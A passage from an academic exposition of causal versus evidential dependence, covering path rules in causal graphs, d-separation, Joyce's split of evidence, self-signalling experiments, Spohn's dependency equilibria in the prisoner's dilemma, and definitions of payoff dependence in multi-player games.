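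- Tampering causes a low reading, and a low reading is evidence of a storm, but tampering and storms are independent.

### Tracing paths through a graph

In the 1920s, the geneticist Sewall Wright worked out rules for reading correlations off diagrams of this kind. When nothing else is known, X can be evidence about Z if and only if an allowed path along the arrows connects them. A path is allowed if it goes only forwards, only backwards (from effect to cause), or backwards and then forwards, but not if it goes forwards and then backwards.

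The path from Ada's act leads backwards to the disposition, then forwards to Bea's act and the payoff. The path from tampering leads forwards to the reading and stops there, because it could reach the storm only by going backwards. *Causal reasoning and backtracking* (Joyce, 2009) calls common effects such as the reading "evidential dead ends". The rule for causal dependence is stricter. Only forward steps count, because setting X deletes the arrows into it and so removes every path that begins with a backward step.

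This explains why the order of the links matters. If the second link is causal, the path leaves the middle variable by a forward step, which is allowed after any permitted path. So an open path always connects the two ends of the chain. If the first link is causal, the path arrives at the middle variable by a forward step. Whether it can continue depends on where the middle variable's evidence about the third variable comes from. If it comes from one of the middle variable's other causes, the path is closed.

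Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, considers whether this asymmetry could serve as a definition of causation. On the proposed definition, X causes Y if and only if

- X is correlated with Y
- everything correlated with X is correlated with Y
- something correlated with Y is not correlated with X

A storm and a low reading fit the definition because whatever is correlated with the storm is also correlated with the reading, while tampering is correlated with the reading but not with the storm. Papineau notes that the definition follows from standard principles linking causes and correlations if every quantity has an independent source of variation. One of these principles, the faithfulness condition, is that causally linked quantities are always correlated. The twins' savings violate it when the disposition's coefficient is 0.16. In that case, Bea's act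 causes the savings to survive, and Ada's act is correlated with Bea's act but not with the savings. Papineau endorsed a theory of this type in earlier work but now rejects such theories because the principles have exceptions.

### What happens when some variables are known

Wright's rule needs an extension for cases like the low needle, where somebody already has information. Pearl's criterion, d-separation, provides one. Known variables block a path if

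- the path runs through a known variable that is not a common effect on that path, or
- the path runs through a common effect, and neither that variable nor anything downstream of it is known

X and Z are d-separated if the known variables block every path between them. In that case, neither can be evidence about the other, whatever the numbers in the model. If some path is open, X and Z are normally dependent, though the dependence along different paths can cancel out, as it did for Ada's savings.

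Knowing Cheryl's potassium level blocks the path from banana to migraine, while knowing the barometer reading opens the path from tampering to storm. The clause about downstream variables applies to a neighbour who can't see the barometer but sees its owner take in the washing because of the reading. Tampering and storms become dependent for the neighbour too.

Selecting cases by a common effect opens the path in the same way. In an example that Joyce adapts from the statistician Joseph Berkson, a dean replaces a philosophy department with people who are witty, attractive or both. Suppose that half of all candidates are witty, half are attractive, the two qualities are independent, and the dean hires everyone who qualifies. Two thirds of the new department are then witty. Only half of the attractive members are witty, but all of the unattractive ones are, since otherwise they would not have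 been hired. Learning that a new professor is attractive therefore gives us evidence that he is not witty, although looks have no influence on wit and the two have no common cause.

In Papineau's example, anxiety and weight both raise blood pressure but are otherwise unrelated. They will be negatively correlated among people with the same blood pressure, so a researcher who studied only those people might wrongly conclude that anxiety and weight are causally linked.

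### Weak transitivity

Suppose X and Y are dependent, and so are Y and Z, but we don't know the graph. We cannot conclude that X and Z are dependent, but we can often conclude that they are dependent either outright or once Y is known. This property is called weak transitivity. *Sequences of regressions and their dependences* (2011) points out that writers have used that name for two different properties, and calls this one singleton transitivity.

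*Faithfulness of Probability Distributions and Graphs* (2017) proves that if a graph has an open path from X to Y and another from Y to Z, then an open path always connects X to Z, either when Y is known or when Y is unknown. The proof joins the two paths at Y. If Y is a common effect where they meet, the joined path is open when Y is known, and otherwise it is open when Y is unknown.

Probabilities satisfy it only in certain cases. *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (2013) relies on it holding when all the variables have two values and when they follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The product rule shows why two values are enough. If X and Z are independent once Y is known, the difference X makes to the probability of Z is the difference X makes to the probability of Y multiplied by the difference Y makes to the probability of Z. Both differences are nonzero,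 so X and Z must be dependent when Y is not known. In the Gaussian case, the same argument works with correlation coefficients.

Tampering and storms are unconditionally independent, so weak transitivity implies that they are dependent given the reading, as the figures of 0.3 and 1 show. Weak transitivity also applies to Ada's savings in the version where the two routes cancel. Learning only what Ada did doesn't change the probability that her savings survive, but given that Bea cooperated, that probability is 0.54 if Ada cooperated and 0.62 if she didn't.

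The three-position heater dial is a counterexample to the rule, because Ada's pressing the button and the heater's running are independent whether or not anyone knows the dial's position.

The four combinations for a chain from X to Y to Z have the following results. The conditions given are sufficient for the dependence, but not always necessary.

| Links | Dependence of Z on X | When it is guaranteed |
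|---|---|---|
| Cause, cause | Causal | X affects Z only through Y, nothing influences both Y and Z except by way of X, and Y has two values |
| Evidence, evidence | Evidential | Y screens off X from Z, and Y has two values |
| Evidence, cause | Evidential, and also causal if X influences Z | For evidential dependence: Y screens off X from Z, nothing influences both Y and Z, and Y has two values |
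| Cause, evidence | Causal, evidential, both or neither | For evidential dependence: X is also evidence of Y, Y screens off X from Z, and Y has two values. If Y is a common effect of X and Z and nothing else connects them, there is no dependence |

### Splitting the evidence in two

An act can have both forward and backward paths to an outcome. In Joyce's example, somebody finds a student, Jacob, cramming before an exam. Cramming slightly improves his chances, but students who cram have often neglected to study earlier, so seeing Jacob cram is evidence that he will do badly.

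Joyce divides the evidence that a cause c provides about its effect e into two parts:

P(e | c) − P(e) = F + B

F is the cause-to-effect part, which travels along forward paths. B is the backtracking part, which travels back to the causes of c and then forwards to e. To calculate F, we first need the probability of e if c is set from outside. Pearl's formula for this averages over the direct causes of c, here written v, using the probabilities they had before anyone learned c:

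P(e | do(c)) = Σ_v P(v) × P(e | c, v)

F is this probability minus its average over the cause's possible values, weighted by how likely each value is. Joyce does not subtract P(e) instead, because e may already be probable largely as a result of c being probable, and subtracting P(e) would then remove much of the cause-to-effect evidence that F is meant to measure. B is the total minus F.

Suppose half of all students have prepared, and 20% of the prepared students cram, compared with 80% of the unprepared. The chances of passing are as follows.

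| | Crams | Does not cram |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unprepared | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Overall, 60% of students pass, but only 50% of those who cram do, so learning that Jacob is cramming lowers his chance of passing by 0.1. If someone made him cram, his chance would be 0.65, the average of 0.9 and 0.4. If someone stopped him, it would be 0.55. The average of 0.65 and 0.55 is 0.6, so F is +0.05 and B is −0.15.

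If we already know whether Jacob has prepared, B is zero and all the evidence is cause-to-effect. If an act has no forward path to an outcome, as with Ada's act and her savings, F is zero and all the evidence is backtracking.

Expected payoffs can be split in the same way. In the original prisoner's dilemma, Ada's expected payoff is 0.28 higher if she cooperates, which is the sum of −1 from cause-to-effect dependence and +1.28 from backtracking dependence. Defenders of EDT and CDT can therefore agree on every number in the case and disagree only about whether the 1.28 is a reason to act.

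Joyce wants his split to be acceptable to philosophers who disagree about what causation is. He shows that one gets the same F and B by considering

- interventions
- the most similar possibilities in which the cause occurs
- background factors that the cause does not influence

He also thinks it is a mistake to tie the formula for P(e | do(c)) closely to interventions. We can rarely learn that something has happened while ignoring everything it reveals about the past. But we can suppose that it happens and consider only what would follow from it, whether or not any intervention is possible.

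The agreement holds only if each approach describes the causal situation correctly, and probabilities alone do not determine which description is correct. Joyce imagines a drug trial in which 60% of patients aged 65 and under recover, with or without the drug. Among patients under 25, 25% recover with the drug and 67% without it, while among those aged 25 to 65, 83% recover with it and 50% without it. The drug might really harm the young and help the middle-aged, for example because the two groups naturally produce different amounts of some protein. Or the age difference might be a spurious correlation. The values of F and B depend on which is true, so we need causal knowledge to separate the two kinds of evidence.

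### Causal and evidential "if"

Ordinary conditional sentences can express either causal or evidential dependence. Günther (2022) discusses an example from the linguist Angelika Kratzer in *Causal and Evidential Conditionals*. Whenever King Ludwig of Bavaria is in his castle, the flag is up and the lights are on. You see that the lights are on but the flag is down, and you say, "If the flag had been up, the King would have been in the castle." This is reasonable if you mean that the flag would have been evidence of the King's presence, but absurd if you mean that raising it would have brought him there.

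Günther gives truth conditions for both readings. He represents an agent's causal beliefs with structural equations, here "the flag is up if and only if the King is in" and likewise for the lights.

On the causal reading, we replace the equation for the "if" part with the supposed value, keep the other equations unchanged, and check whether the "then" part follows. Putting the flag up this way does not affect where the King is, so the conditional fails.

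On the evidential reading, we start with the possibilities in which the "if" part is true. We keep those that preserve the most facts the agent is certain of, and break ties by choosing those that satisfy the most equations. The conditional holds if the "then" part is true in all that remain. Here, you are certain that the lights are on, so we keep that fact, and we suppose that the flag is up. Only the King's presence then fits both equations, so the conditional holds.

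Another of his examples has the same structure as the barometer. A town has two snack bars, and as you approach it you meet a man eating a hamburger, so at least one must be open. You can reasonably say that if snack bar A is closed, snack bar B is open. But once you have seen that A is open, you shouldn't say that B would be open if A were closed, because closing A would do nothing to open B. The hamburger is a common effect of the snack bars, so knowing about it makes whether one is open evidence about whether the other is, even though neither influences the other.

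Grammar does not reliably separate the evidential reading from the causal one. "If the flag had been up" is subjunctive but evidential, while "If the interview goes well, Tom will leave it smiling" is indicative but causal.

Günther's definitions produce the same broken chain for the barometer as the probabilities do. Suppose you are sure that nobody has tampered with it, but you haven't looked at the reading. You should accept "If someone tampered with the barometer, it would read low" on the causal interpretation, and "If it reads low, a storm is coming" on the evidential interpretation. But you should reject "If someone tampered with it, a storm is coming" on both interpretations. The evidential step from the reading to the storm relies on your belief that nobody tampered with the barometer, and supposing that someone did removes that belief.

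Günther's account determines only whether an agent should believe a conditional. It does not measure how much one thing raises the probability of another, and Günther acknowledges that it cannot represent uncertainty about causal relations.

### Acting to produce a good sign

People sometimes behave as if they could bring about an outcome by causing something that is only evidence of it. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. Between the two trials, they told some students that an increase in their tolerance of the cold after exercise was a sign of a long life, and told others that a decrease was.

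Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, describe the procedure. The students first kept a hand in the water until they could no longer stand the pain. The experimenters then told them that exercise affected cold tolerance differently in people with an inborn heart condition that shortened life, and showed them charts of life expectancy for the two types of heart. After a minute on an exercise bicycle, the students repeated the test. Most changed their tolerance in the direction that suggested a healthy heart.

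The students were in effect tampering with a barometer:

deliberate effort → change in tolerance ← type of heart

A student's choice of how long to endure the cold affects the measurement, which is supposed to be evidence about her heart. But her effort doesn't change her heart, and a change in the measurement that she knows she produced on purpose gives her no evidence about it.

It may tell her something if she is unsure whether she made an effort. With the barometer's numbers, and a healthy heart in place of the storm, a student who knew she had tried would put the probability of a healthy heart at 0.3. A student who had no idea whether she had tried would put it at 0.46, and one who was convinced she hadn't would be certain that her heart was healthy. The reassurance therefore depends on not recognising the effort. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, reports that most of the students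 did deny having tried to shift their tolerance.

Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of these students believed both that they had tried to change their tolerance and that they had not, and were unaware of the first belief. Mele doesn't think this follows. Wanting a healthy heart and believing that a change in tolerance would be a good sign could lead the students to endure more or less cold without believing at any level that they were doing it on purpose. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that motivation would have to accomplish a lot on this account, because a student can shift her tolerance only if she registers in some way both its natural level and the level she is shifting it to. This dispute makes little difference to the chain of evidence. On both accounts, the student reads the result as a sign about her heart because she does not consciously attribute it to her own effort.

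Mijović-Prelec and Prelec model such behaviour by adding a second term to the agent's payoff. If x is how long the student keeps her hand in the water and θ is her sensitivity to cold, which she cannot observe directly, then

total utility = u(x, θ) + λ × Σ_θ v(θ) × P(θ | x)

Here u is the discomfort or pleasure of the act itself, v(θ) is the relief or anxiety she would feel on learning that her sensitivity is θ, and λ is the weight she gives to such news. The second term is an evidential expectation of the kind EDT uses, but it measures how she feels about the news. A student who values the news can gain from acting even though her heart stays the same.

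Later researchers have focused on how people avoid seeing what they are doing. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, propose that people intervene but choose to view their act as an observation, and that they can do this only when the situation is vague enough to allow either view. *Effort denial in self-deception* describes an experiment in which women changed their tolerance of pain to get a good sign about the future quality of their skin, but their reports of how hard they had tried suggested the opposite.

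Quattrone and Tversky also ran an experiment with the links in the other order. They gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide the margin of victory in an election. Under one theory, but not the other, a student could imagine that by voting she would induce like-minded people to vote too. Her own vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but more students said they would vote when given the theory that made voting a sign of what others would do.

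Quattrone and Tversky call this the voter's illusion, and a student would be under an illusion if she thought her vote caused the others to vote. But she could follow the same chain without making that mistake, as Ada does with Bea. If like-minded people tend to decide alike, her voting is evidence that they will vote, and their votes do affect the result. The cold-water students can't argue this way, because their chain fails once they admit to the effort.

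## Games in which the players' choices are correlated

Ada's reasoning, from her act to Bea's and from Bea's act to her own payoff, gave the wrong answer when the twins' disposition also affected her savings directly. This cannot happen in a normal-form game, which consists of a list of players, a list of acts for each, and a table giving every player's payoff for each combination of acts. If Ada gets u(a, b) when she does a and Bea does b, then nothing else influences her payoff, and

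E[U | a] = Σ_b P(b | a) × u(a, b)

The payoff table of a normal-form game fixes what each combination of acts is worth, leaving open only how probable each combination is. The step from evidence to cause is therefore safe. To write the savings example as a normal-form game, we would have to add the disposition as an extra player, which game theorists call "nature".

Game theorists usually assume that the players' acts are independent. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed dropping this assumption. Spohn (2003) recounts in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* that he had the idea in 1982 but dismissed it as nonsense because it seemed to require players to influence each other.

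### What a player compares

In an equilibrium, no player can expect to do better by acting differently. Whether a set of choices is an equilibrium therefore depends on what each player would expect the others to do if she acted differently, and there are three common assumptions about this.

In a Nash equilibrium, the players' acts are independent. Ada compares her own acts while holding the probabilities of Bea's acts fixed. In the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect.

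The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibria. A mediator draws a combination of acts from a joint distribution that both players know, and privately tells each player her own part. Ada's instruction is then evidence about Bea's. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying her instruction, given what she can infer from it about the other player.

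In Spohn's dependency equilibrium, Ada's expectations about Bea change with the act she is considering.

| | What Ada expects of Bea if she does a | What Ada expects of Bea if she switches to a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | P(b) | P(b) |
| Correlated equilibrium | P(b given a) | P(b given a) |
| Dependency equilibrium | P(b given a) | P(b given a′) |

Written as formulas, the last two conditions differ by a single prime, as Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus point out in a later paper, also called *Dependency Equilibria*. For every act a that has positive probability and every alternative a′, they require

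- correlated equilibrium: Σ_b P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ_b P(b | a) × u(a′, b)
- dependency equilibrium: Σ_b P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ_b P(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

and the same for Bea. The first condition treats disobeying as an intervention, which cuts Ada's act off from her instruction. The second treats the alternative act as evidence, as EDT does.

Correlated equilibria can improve on Nash equilibria. In Hawk and Dove, two players, Ada and Bea, each choose to yield or insist. Each gets 6 if both yield and 0 if both insist. If only one insists, she gets 7 and the other gets 2. Suppose a mediator tells both to yield half the time, and otherwise tells one of them, chosen at random, to insist and the other to yield. If Ada is told to yield, the probability that Bea will yield too is 2/3, so yielding and insisting both give Ada an expected payoff of about 4.67 and she has no reason to disobey. If Ada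 is told to insist, she knows that Bea will yield, so she gets 7 by insisting and would get only 6 by yielding. Each player expects 5.25 overall, compared with 4.67 in the best Nash equilibrium that treats them equally. Always yielding would give each of them 6, but it is not a correlated equilibrium because either could get 7 by insisting. It is a dependency equilibrium, because each player may take her own insisting as evidence that the other will insist.

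In the prisoner's dilemma, correlation of Aumann's kind doesn't help the players cooperate. Suppose a mediator tells Ada to cooperate, and this makes it very likely that Bea will cooperate too. When Ada considers defecting, she keeps the same expectation about Bea, and defecting gives her 1 more whatever Bea does. She will therefore disobey any instruction to cooperate, and the only correlated equilibrium is joint defection.

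### Cooperation as a dependency equilibrium

Spohn found a family of dependency equilibria for the prisoner's dilemma in which each player cooperates with probability x.

| | Bea cooperates | Bea defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ada cooperates | x(1 + x)/2 | x(1 − x)/2 |
| Ada defects | x(1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

At x = 0.5, the players both cooperate with probability 0.375 and both defect with the same probability, while each mixed combination has probability 0.125. If Ada cooperates, Bea cooperates with probability 0.375/0.5 = 0.75, so cooperating is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If Ada defects, Bea cooperates with probability 0.25, so defecting is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. Neither act is better, so Ada has no reason to change. If she had kept the expectation of 0.75 while considering defection, as in a correlated equilibrium, defecting would have seemed worth 2.5.

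For any x strictly between 0 and 1, each act is worth 1 + x. Ada's cooperating always raises the probability that Bea cooperates by 0.5. Since Bea's cooperation is worth 2 to Ada, this exactly offsets the 1 she loses by not defecting.

In a dependency equilibrium, every act with positive probability must be a best act. The twins from the original example do not meet this condition. Ada's cooperating raises the probability that Bea cooperates by more than 0.5, so cooperating is worth more than defecting, yet each twin defects half the time. Correlation between the players' acts is therefore not enough for a dependency equilibrium.

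At x = 0.9, each act is worth 1.9, and at x = 1 both players are certain to cooperate. But then defecting has probability zero, and P(b | a) has no value when a has probability zero, since calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Spohn's definition deals with this by approaching such cases gradually. A joint distribution p is a dependency equilibrium if there is a sequence of distributions p₁, p₂, … that converges to p, in which every combination of acts has positive probability, and

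lim Σ_b pᵣ(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ lim Σ_b pᵣ(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

for every act a with positive probability in p and every alternative a′. The limits are taken as r grows, and the same condition applies to Bea.

Letting x approach 1 gives such a sequence. The probability that Bea cooperates if Ada defects approaches 0.5, so the value of defecting approaches 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, which is also the value of cooperating. Joint cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium, and no other dependency equilibrium of this game gives either player more than 2.

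This equilibrium depends on a belief about an act that nobody performs. Ada has no reason to defect as long as she thinks that, if she did, Bea would cooperate with probability at most 0.5. If she thinks that Bea would cooperate anyway, defecting is worth 3. Ada could hold either belief while being certain that both players will cooperate. The definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists, so joint cooperation can be an equilibrium even if the players don't have the beliefs that would support it. Spohn and colleagues also give a version without sequences, in which the players' beliefs include probabilities conditional on acts they are sure will not happen.

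### Good and bad equilibria

The same freedom makes many other outcomes equilibria. Spohn and colleagues prove that any combination of acts that is at least as good for every player as a given dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. This is possible because the players can be nearly certain of the better combination while treating any departure from it as a sign that they are in the worse equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, they expect joint cooperation but take a defection to indicate joint defection.

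The players can also be stuck with bad outcomes. In the game Hi-Lo, two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low" and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing differently is a dependency equilibrium. Each player believes that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does, so both acts are worth 0 to her and she sees no way to improve.

Spohn found a second family of equilibria for the prisoner's dilemma, some of which favour one player. At one extreme, three outcomes each have probability 1/3: both players cooperate, both defect, or Ada defects while Bea cooperates. Ada then expects 2 whatever she does, while Bea expects 1, which she could guarantee by defecting. Spohn and colleagues prove that no player can expect less than she can guarantee herself, but they leave open how players should choose among the remaining equilibria.

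### The causal loop

The obvious objection to dependency equilibria is that they require a causal loop. Bea's act could depend on Ada's if Bea chose after watching Ada. But in a dependency equilibrium Ada's act also depends on Bea's, and two acts cannot cause each other.

In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) replies with Reichenbach's principle that a correlation may come from a common cause. An agent's act results from her decision situation, by which Spohn means her beliefs, desires and intentions when she chooses. If something connects the players' decision situations, their acts can be correlated without either act influencing the other.

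His longer paper supports this with a theorem about leaving variables out of a causal model. Suppose that the variables have a fixed order in time. B appears to depend directly on an earlier variable A if A is still evidence about B when we know every other variable in the model that precedes B. If we obtained the model by deleting a variable C from a fuller one, such a dependence can stand for any of four things in the fuller model:

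- A directly influences B
- A influences C, which influences B
- C influences both A and B
- C influences both B and some variable D that precedes B, and A also influences D

The barometer illustrates the last possibility. A fall in air pressure causes a low reading and later a storm. Tampering with the barometer also causes a low reading. If we delete air pressure from the model, tampering is still evidence against a storm once we know that the reading is low. The coarser model therefore has an arrow from tampering to the storm, although tampering does not cause storms or share a cause with them.

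Conversely, if the coarser model has no arrow between two variables, neither does the fuller one. This converse of the theorem requires faithfulness, because otherwise dependences could cancel exactly, as they did in one version of the example about Ada's savings.

### The twins without their disposition

Suppose we delete the twins' shared disposition from the model, and Ada acts a moment before Bea, who can't see what Ada does. Ada's act is still evidence of Bea's, so the coarser model has an arrow from Ada's act to Bea's. No other variable in the model precedes Bea's act, which rules out the fourth possibility. The arrow could stand for any of the first three, and here it stands for a common cause, the deleted disposition.

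But the model is now identical to the earlier one in which Bea watches Ada and usually copies her. A causal decision theorist who read the arrow as causal would therefore cooperate, though she would defect if the disposition were put back in the model.

If Bea acts first, the arrow runs from Bea's act to Ada's. Intervening on Ada's act deletes that arrow, so the causal decision theorist defects even if her model omits the disposition. Her choice would therefore depend on which prisoner acted first, though neither can observe the other. EDT recommends cooperating in all these models, because deleting a variable doesn't change the joint probabilities of the remaining variables.

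Spohn's theorem therefore answers the objection that correlated choices require a causal loop, but it does not show that Ada should cooperate. Lewis could accept that the prisoners' choices have a common cause and still recommend defecting for his original reason.

### Putting the decision into the model

Spohn wants to show that cooperation can be rational without abandoning causal reasoning. He therefore adds a variable for the agent's decision situation, which causes her act and may have other effects. He calls such models reflexive because the agent represents her own state of mind in them.

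He first applies them to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone offers you $10,000 if at midnight you firmly intend to drink a toxin the following noon. The toxin would make you terribly sick for three hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you get the money even if you don't drink. But by noon you will have no reason to drink, and you know this in advance, so it seems you can't form the intention.

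In Spohn's model, your decision to drink causes both the scanner's result and the drinking. Drinking by itself only makes you sick, but deciding to drink brings both the sickness and the money, which is better than getting neither. He concludes that you should decide to drink and then drink, without reconsidering at noon.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If the predictor responds to the agent's decision, or to earlier signs of it, then deciding to take one box causes the million to be there. An agent who has only just heard of the problem can regard herself as having long been committed to doing whatever is rational in such cases. But if some earlier factor causes both her decision and the prediction, then on his model she should take both boxes. On his model she should also smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because no decision can influence a gene.

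In the prisoner's dilemma, he assumes that the players' decision situations extend over time and influence each other, but that their acts do not. Deciding to cooperate can then be worthwhile because it affects what the other player decides.

The twins don't meet this condition. Their disposition shaped both of their decision situations, but neither twin's decision influences the other's. Spohn also assumes that an agent knows her own decision situation when she chooses. Ada's act then gives her no further evidence about Bea, so she should defect, just as she should if she knew her disposition. A common cause can therefore correlate the players' choices, but on Spohn's own account it isn't enough to make cooperation rational.

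Spohn's argument also relies on a controversial step. When he removes the decision variable to get back to an ordinary model, he draws arrows from the act to the decision's other effects, including earlier ones. If he had kept the temporal order, as in his general theorem, the arrows from earlier effects would run into the act, and intervening on the act would delete them. He says that the backward arrows represent only a common cause, and that the timing of the other effects should not matter. But with these arrows, a causal decision theorist has to treat the prediction in Newcomb's problem as if her act influenced it, and those who take both boxes deny that it does.

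Spohn anticipates many of the objections in a dialogue with an imaginary opponent. The opponent asks why a prisoner who finds her decision entangled with her partner's should not break the connection and defect. Spohn calls this the hardest question. Someone who abandons the decision to drink the toxin was never fully committed and loses the money, but a prisoner who abandons her commitment seems to harm only her partner. He suggests that some joint commitments may be irrational for either player to break. He then retreats to claiming that players *may* see their decisions as entangled, and that cooperating is rational if they do. This is much weaker than showing that prisoners in separate cells ought to cooperate.

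### Entangled beliefs

In their later paper, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus start from the players' beliefs. They call these beliefs "entangled" if the players take their choices to be correlated, and argue that such beliefs are common because people with a shared background constantly predict one another. For example, the two prisoners may have committed many crimes together before the police separated them.

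The paper extends the definition to any number of players. It also shows that the players' beliefs about everyone's acts form a dependency equilibrium if the players know that they share those beliefs and that everyone maximises conditional expected payoff. Spohn and colleagues acknowledge that this result is as trivial as the corresponding one for Nash equilibria, and that critics might find its assumptions about mutual knowledge unrealistic.

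They therefore also consider players who revise their beliefs step by step. They argue that under each of three revision rules, the beliefs stop changing only at a dependency equilibrium, though they are not guaranteed to stop. Two of the rules adjust each player's probabilities separately and can gradually weaken the correlation, so the third adjusts the probabilities of whole combinations of acts.

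More recently, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) drew on dependency equilibria in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a theoretical study of artificial agents that learn alongside one another. These agents predict their own actions as well as everything else, so what an agent does can be evidence about what similar agents will do. In an "embedded equilibrium", each agent acts optimally given how similar the agents really are. In a "subjective" embedded equilibrium, each acts optimally given its own beliefs, including those about how its behaviour correlates with the others'.

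Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come to play approximately a subjective embedded equilibrium, provided that the true description of their world is among the hypotheses they consider. In such an equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, which may be false. For example, two players who always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma never find out what the other would have done if they had defected, so they cannot learn from experience whether the belief that keeps them cooperating is true.

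## What it could mean for one player's payoff to depend on another's choice

When a game has only two players, it is usually easy to see whose payoff depends on whose choice. For larger games, we could draw an arrow from each player to everyone whose choices her payoff depends on, then follow the arrows to find out who is connected to whom. We would need a definition of payoff dependence to draw the arrows, and following them makes sense only if that relation chains, meaning that if A's payoff depends on B's choice and B's payoff depends on C's choice, then A's payoff depends on C's choice.

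### Five candidate definitions

Let uᵢ be player i's payoff and Xⱼ be player j's choice. "Player i's payoff depends on player j's choice" could mean any of the following:

- functional dependence: Xⱼ appears in the formula for uᵢ, and changing Xⱼ alone changes uᵢ in at least one case
- causal dependence: E[uᵢ | do(Xⱼ = a)] varies with a
- evidential dependence: E[uᵢ | Xⱼ = a] varies with a
- the union of the two: uᵢ depends on Xⱼ causally or evidentially
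- the transitive closure of the union: a chain of players leads from i to j, and each player's payoff depends, causally or evidentially, on the next player's choice

The causal and evidential definitions compare expected payoffs, not whole probability distributions. If one player's choice replaced the other's guaranteed payoff of 5 with an even chance of 0 or 10, this would not count as dependence, because the expected payoff would still be 5. This suits decision theory, since EDT and CDT both rank acts by expected payoff.

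Functional and causal dependence often coincide, but not always. If player 3 copies player 2's choice, and player 1's payoff is a function of player 3's choice alone, then player 2's choice influences player 1's payoff without appearing in the formula for that payoff.

### A three-player example

Players 1, 2 and 3 each choose 0 or 1 without seeing what the others choose. Players 1 and 2 share a disposition like Ada's and Bea's, so their choices match with probability 0.82. Player 3 decides independently of both. Each player is equally likely to choose 0 or 1, and the payoffs are

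u₁ = 4·X₃, u₂ = X₁, u₃ = 5·X₂

Choosing 1 therefore benefits another player without lowering the chooser's own payoff. Player 3 can give 4 units to player 1, player 1 can give 1 unit to player 2, and player 2 can give 5 units to player 3. The table lists which choices each payoff depends on.

| | Functional | Causal | Evidential | Union | Transitive closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's payoff | X₃ | X₃ | X₃ | X₃ | X₁, X₂, X₃ |
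| Player 2's payoff | X₁ | X₁ | X₁, X₂ | X₁, X₂ | X₁, X₂, X₃ |
| Player 3's payoff | X₂ | X₂ | X₁, X₂ | X₁, X₂ | X₁, X₂, X₃ |

The functional and causal columns are the same because no player's choice influences another's. The evidential column has two more entries, both due to the shared disposition. Player 3 can expect 4.1 units (5 × 0.82) if player 1 chooses 1 and 0.9 if player 1 chooses 0, although player 1 gives her nothing. Player 2 can expect 0.82 units if she chooses 1 and 0.18 if she chooses 0, although her choice has no effect on what she receives.

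Under the transitive closure, everyone's payoff depends on everyone's choice. For example, player 1's payoff depends on player 3's choice and player 3's payoff depends on player 2's choice, so player 1's payoff counts as depending on player 2's choice. But player 1's expected payoff is 2 units whether player 2 chooses 0 or 1. This holds whether we learn player 2's choice or set it, so the dependence is neither evidential nor causal.

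The gifts form a loop, from player 3 to player 1, from player 1 to player 2, and from player 2 back to player 3, so the closure of causal dependence alone would also connect everyone. The problem here therefore does not come from mixing causes with evidence.

### Why the links do not join

Payoff dependence relates one player's payoff to another player's choice. Player 1's payoff depends on player 3's choice, and player 3's payoff depends on player 2's choice. Player 1's payoff depends on player 2's choice through player 3 only if a change in player 3's payoff would change her choice.

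For example, a tenant's rent depends on her landlord's decisions, and the landlord's pension depends on a fund manager's decisions. The rent doesn't depend on the fund manager's decisions unless the landlord would respond to a smaller pension by raising the rent.

Influence diagrams are causal graphs that also contain decisions and payoffs. In the usual versions, no arrow may leave a payoff, so a payoff cannot affect a player's choice. To represent a player who reacts to being paid, we have to add an ordinary variable, such as the money in her account, and let her see it before she chooses.

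Even then, she may have no reason to react. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, study when an optimal decision has to respond to a variable. In their example, a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test decides whether to put a lecture online. She should take into account how many graduate students are in the class, because she knows the number and it matters. Illness among the students also matters, but she can't know about it in advance. She does know what the reviewers said about her latest paper, but that has no bearing on the test. For problems with a single decision, Carey and colleagues prove that a graph leaves room for such a response only if

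- the variable influences something the agent observes before choosing
- the agent's choice influences her payoff
- the observation carries information about that payoff beyond what she learns from her choice and her other observations

Player 3 fails the requirement about influence. Her choice affects only player 1's payoff, so all her choices are equally good for her, however much player 2 has given her. A gift of 5, for example, adds 5 to her payoff whichever choice she makes.

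People do return favours. Suppose player 3 sees whether player 2 has given to her before she chooses, and gives to player 1 with probability 0.9 if player 2 gave and 0.1 if not. Player 1 can then expect 3.6 units if player 2 gives and 0.4 if she doesn't, so player 1's payoff now depends causally on player 2's choice. But this is a different game, in which X₃ is no longer independent of X₂. The original links are the same in both games, so we can't tell from them which game the players are in.

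### Separating choices from payoffs

We could try to repair the closure by drawing choices and payoffs as separate points. In the original example, the links would run from X₃ to u₁, from X₁ to u₂ and from X₂ to u₃, with an evidential link between X₁ and X₂. Following these links gives exactly the evidential column of the table.

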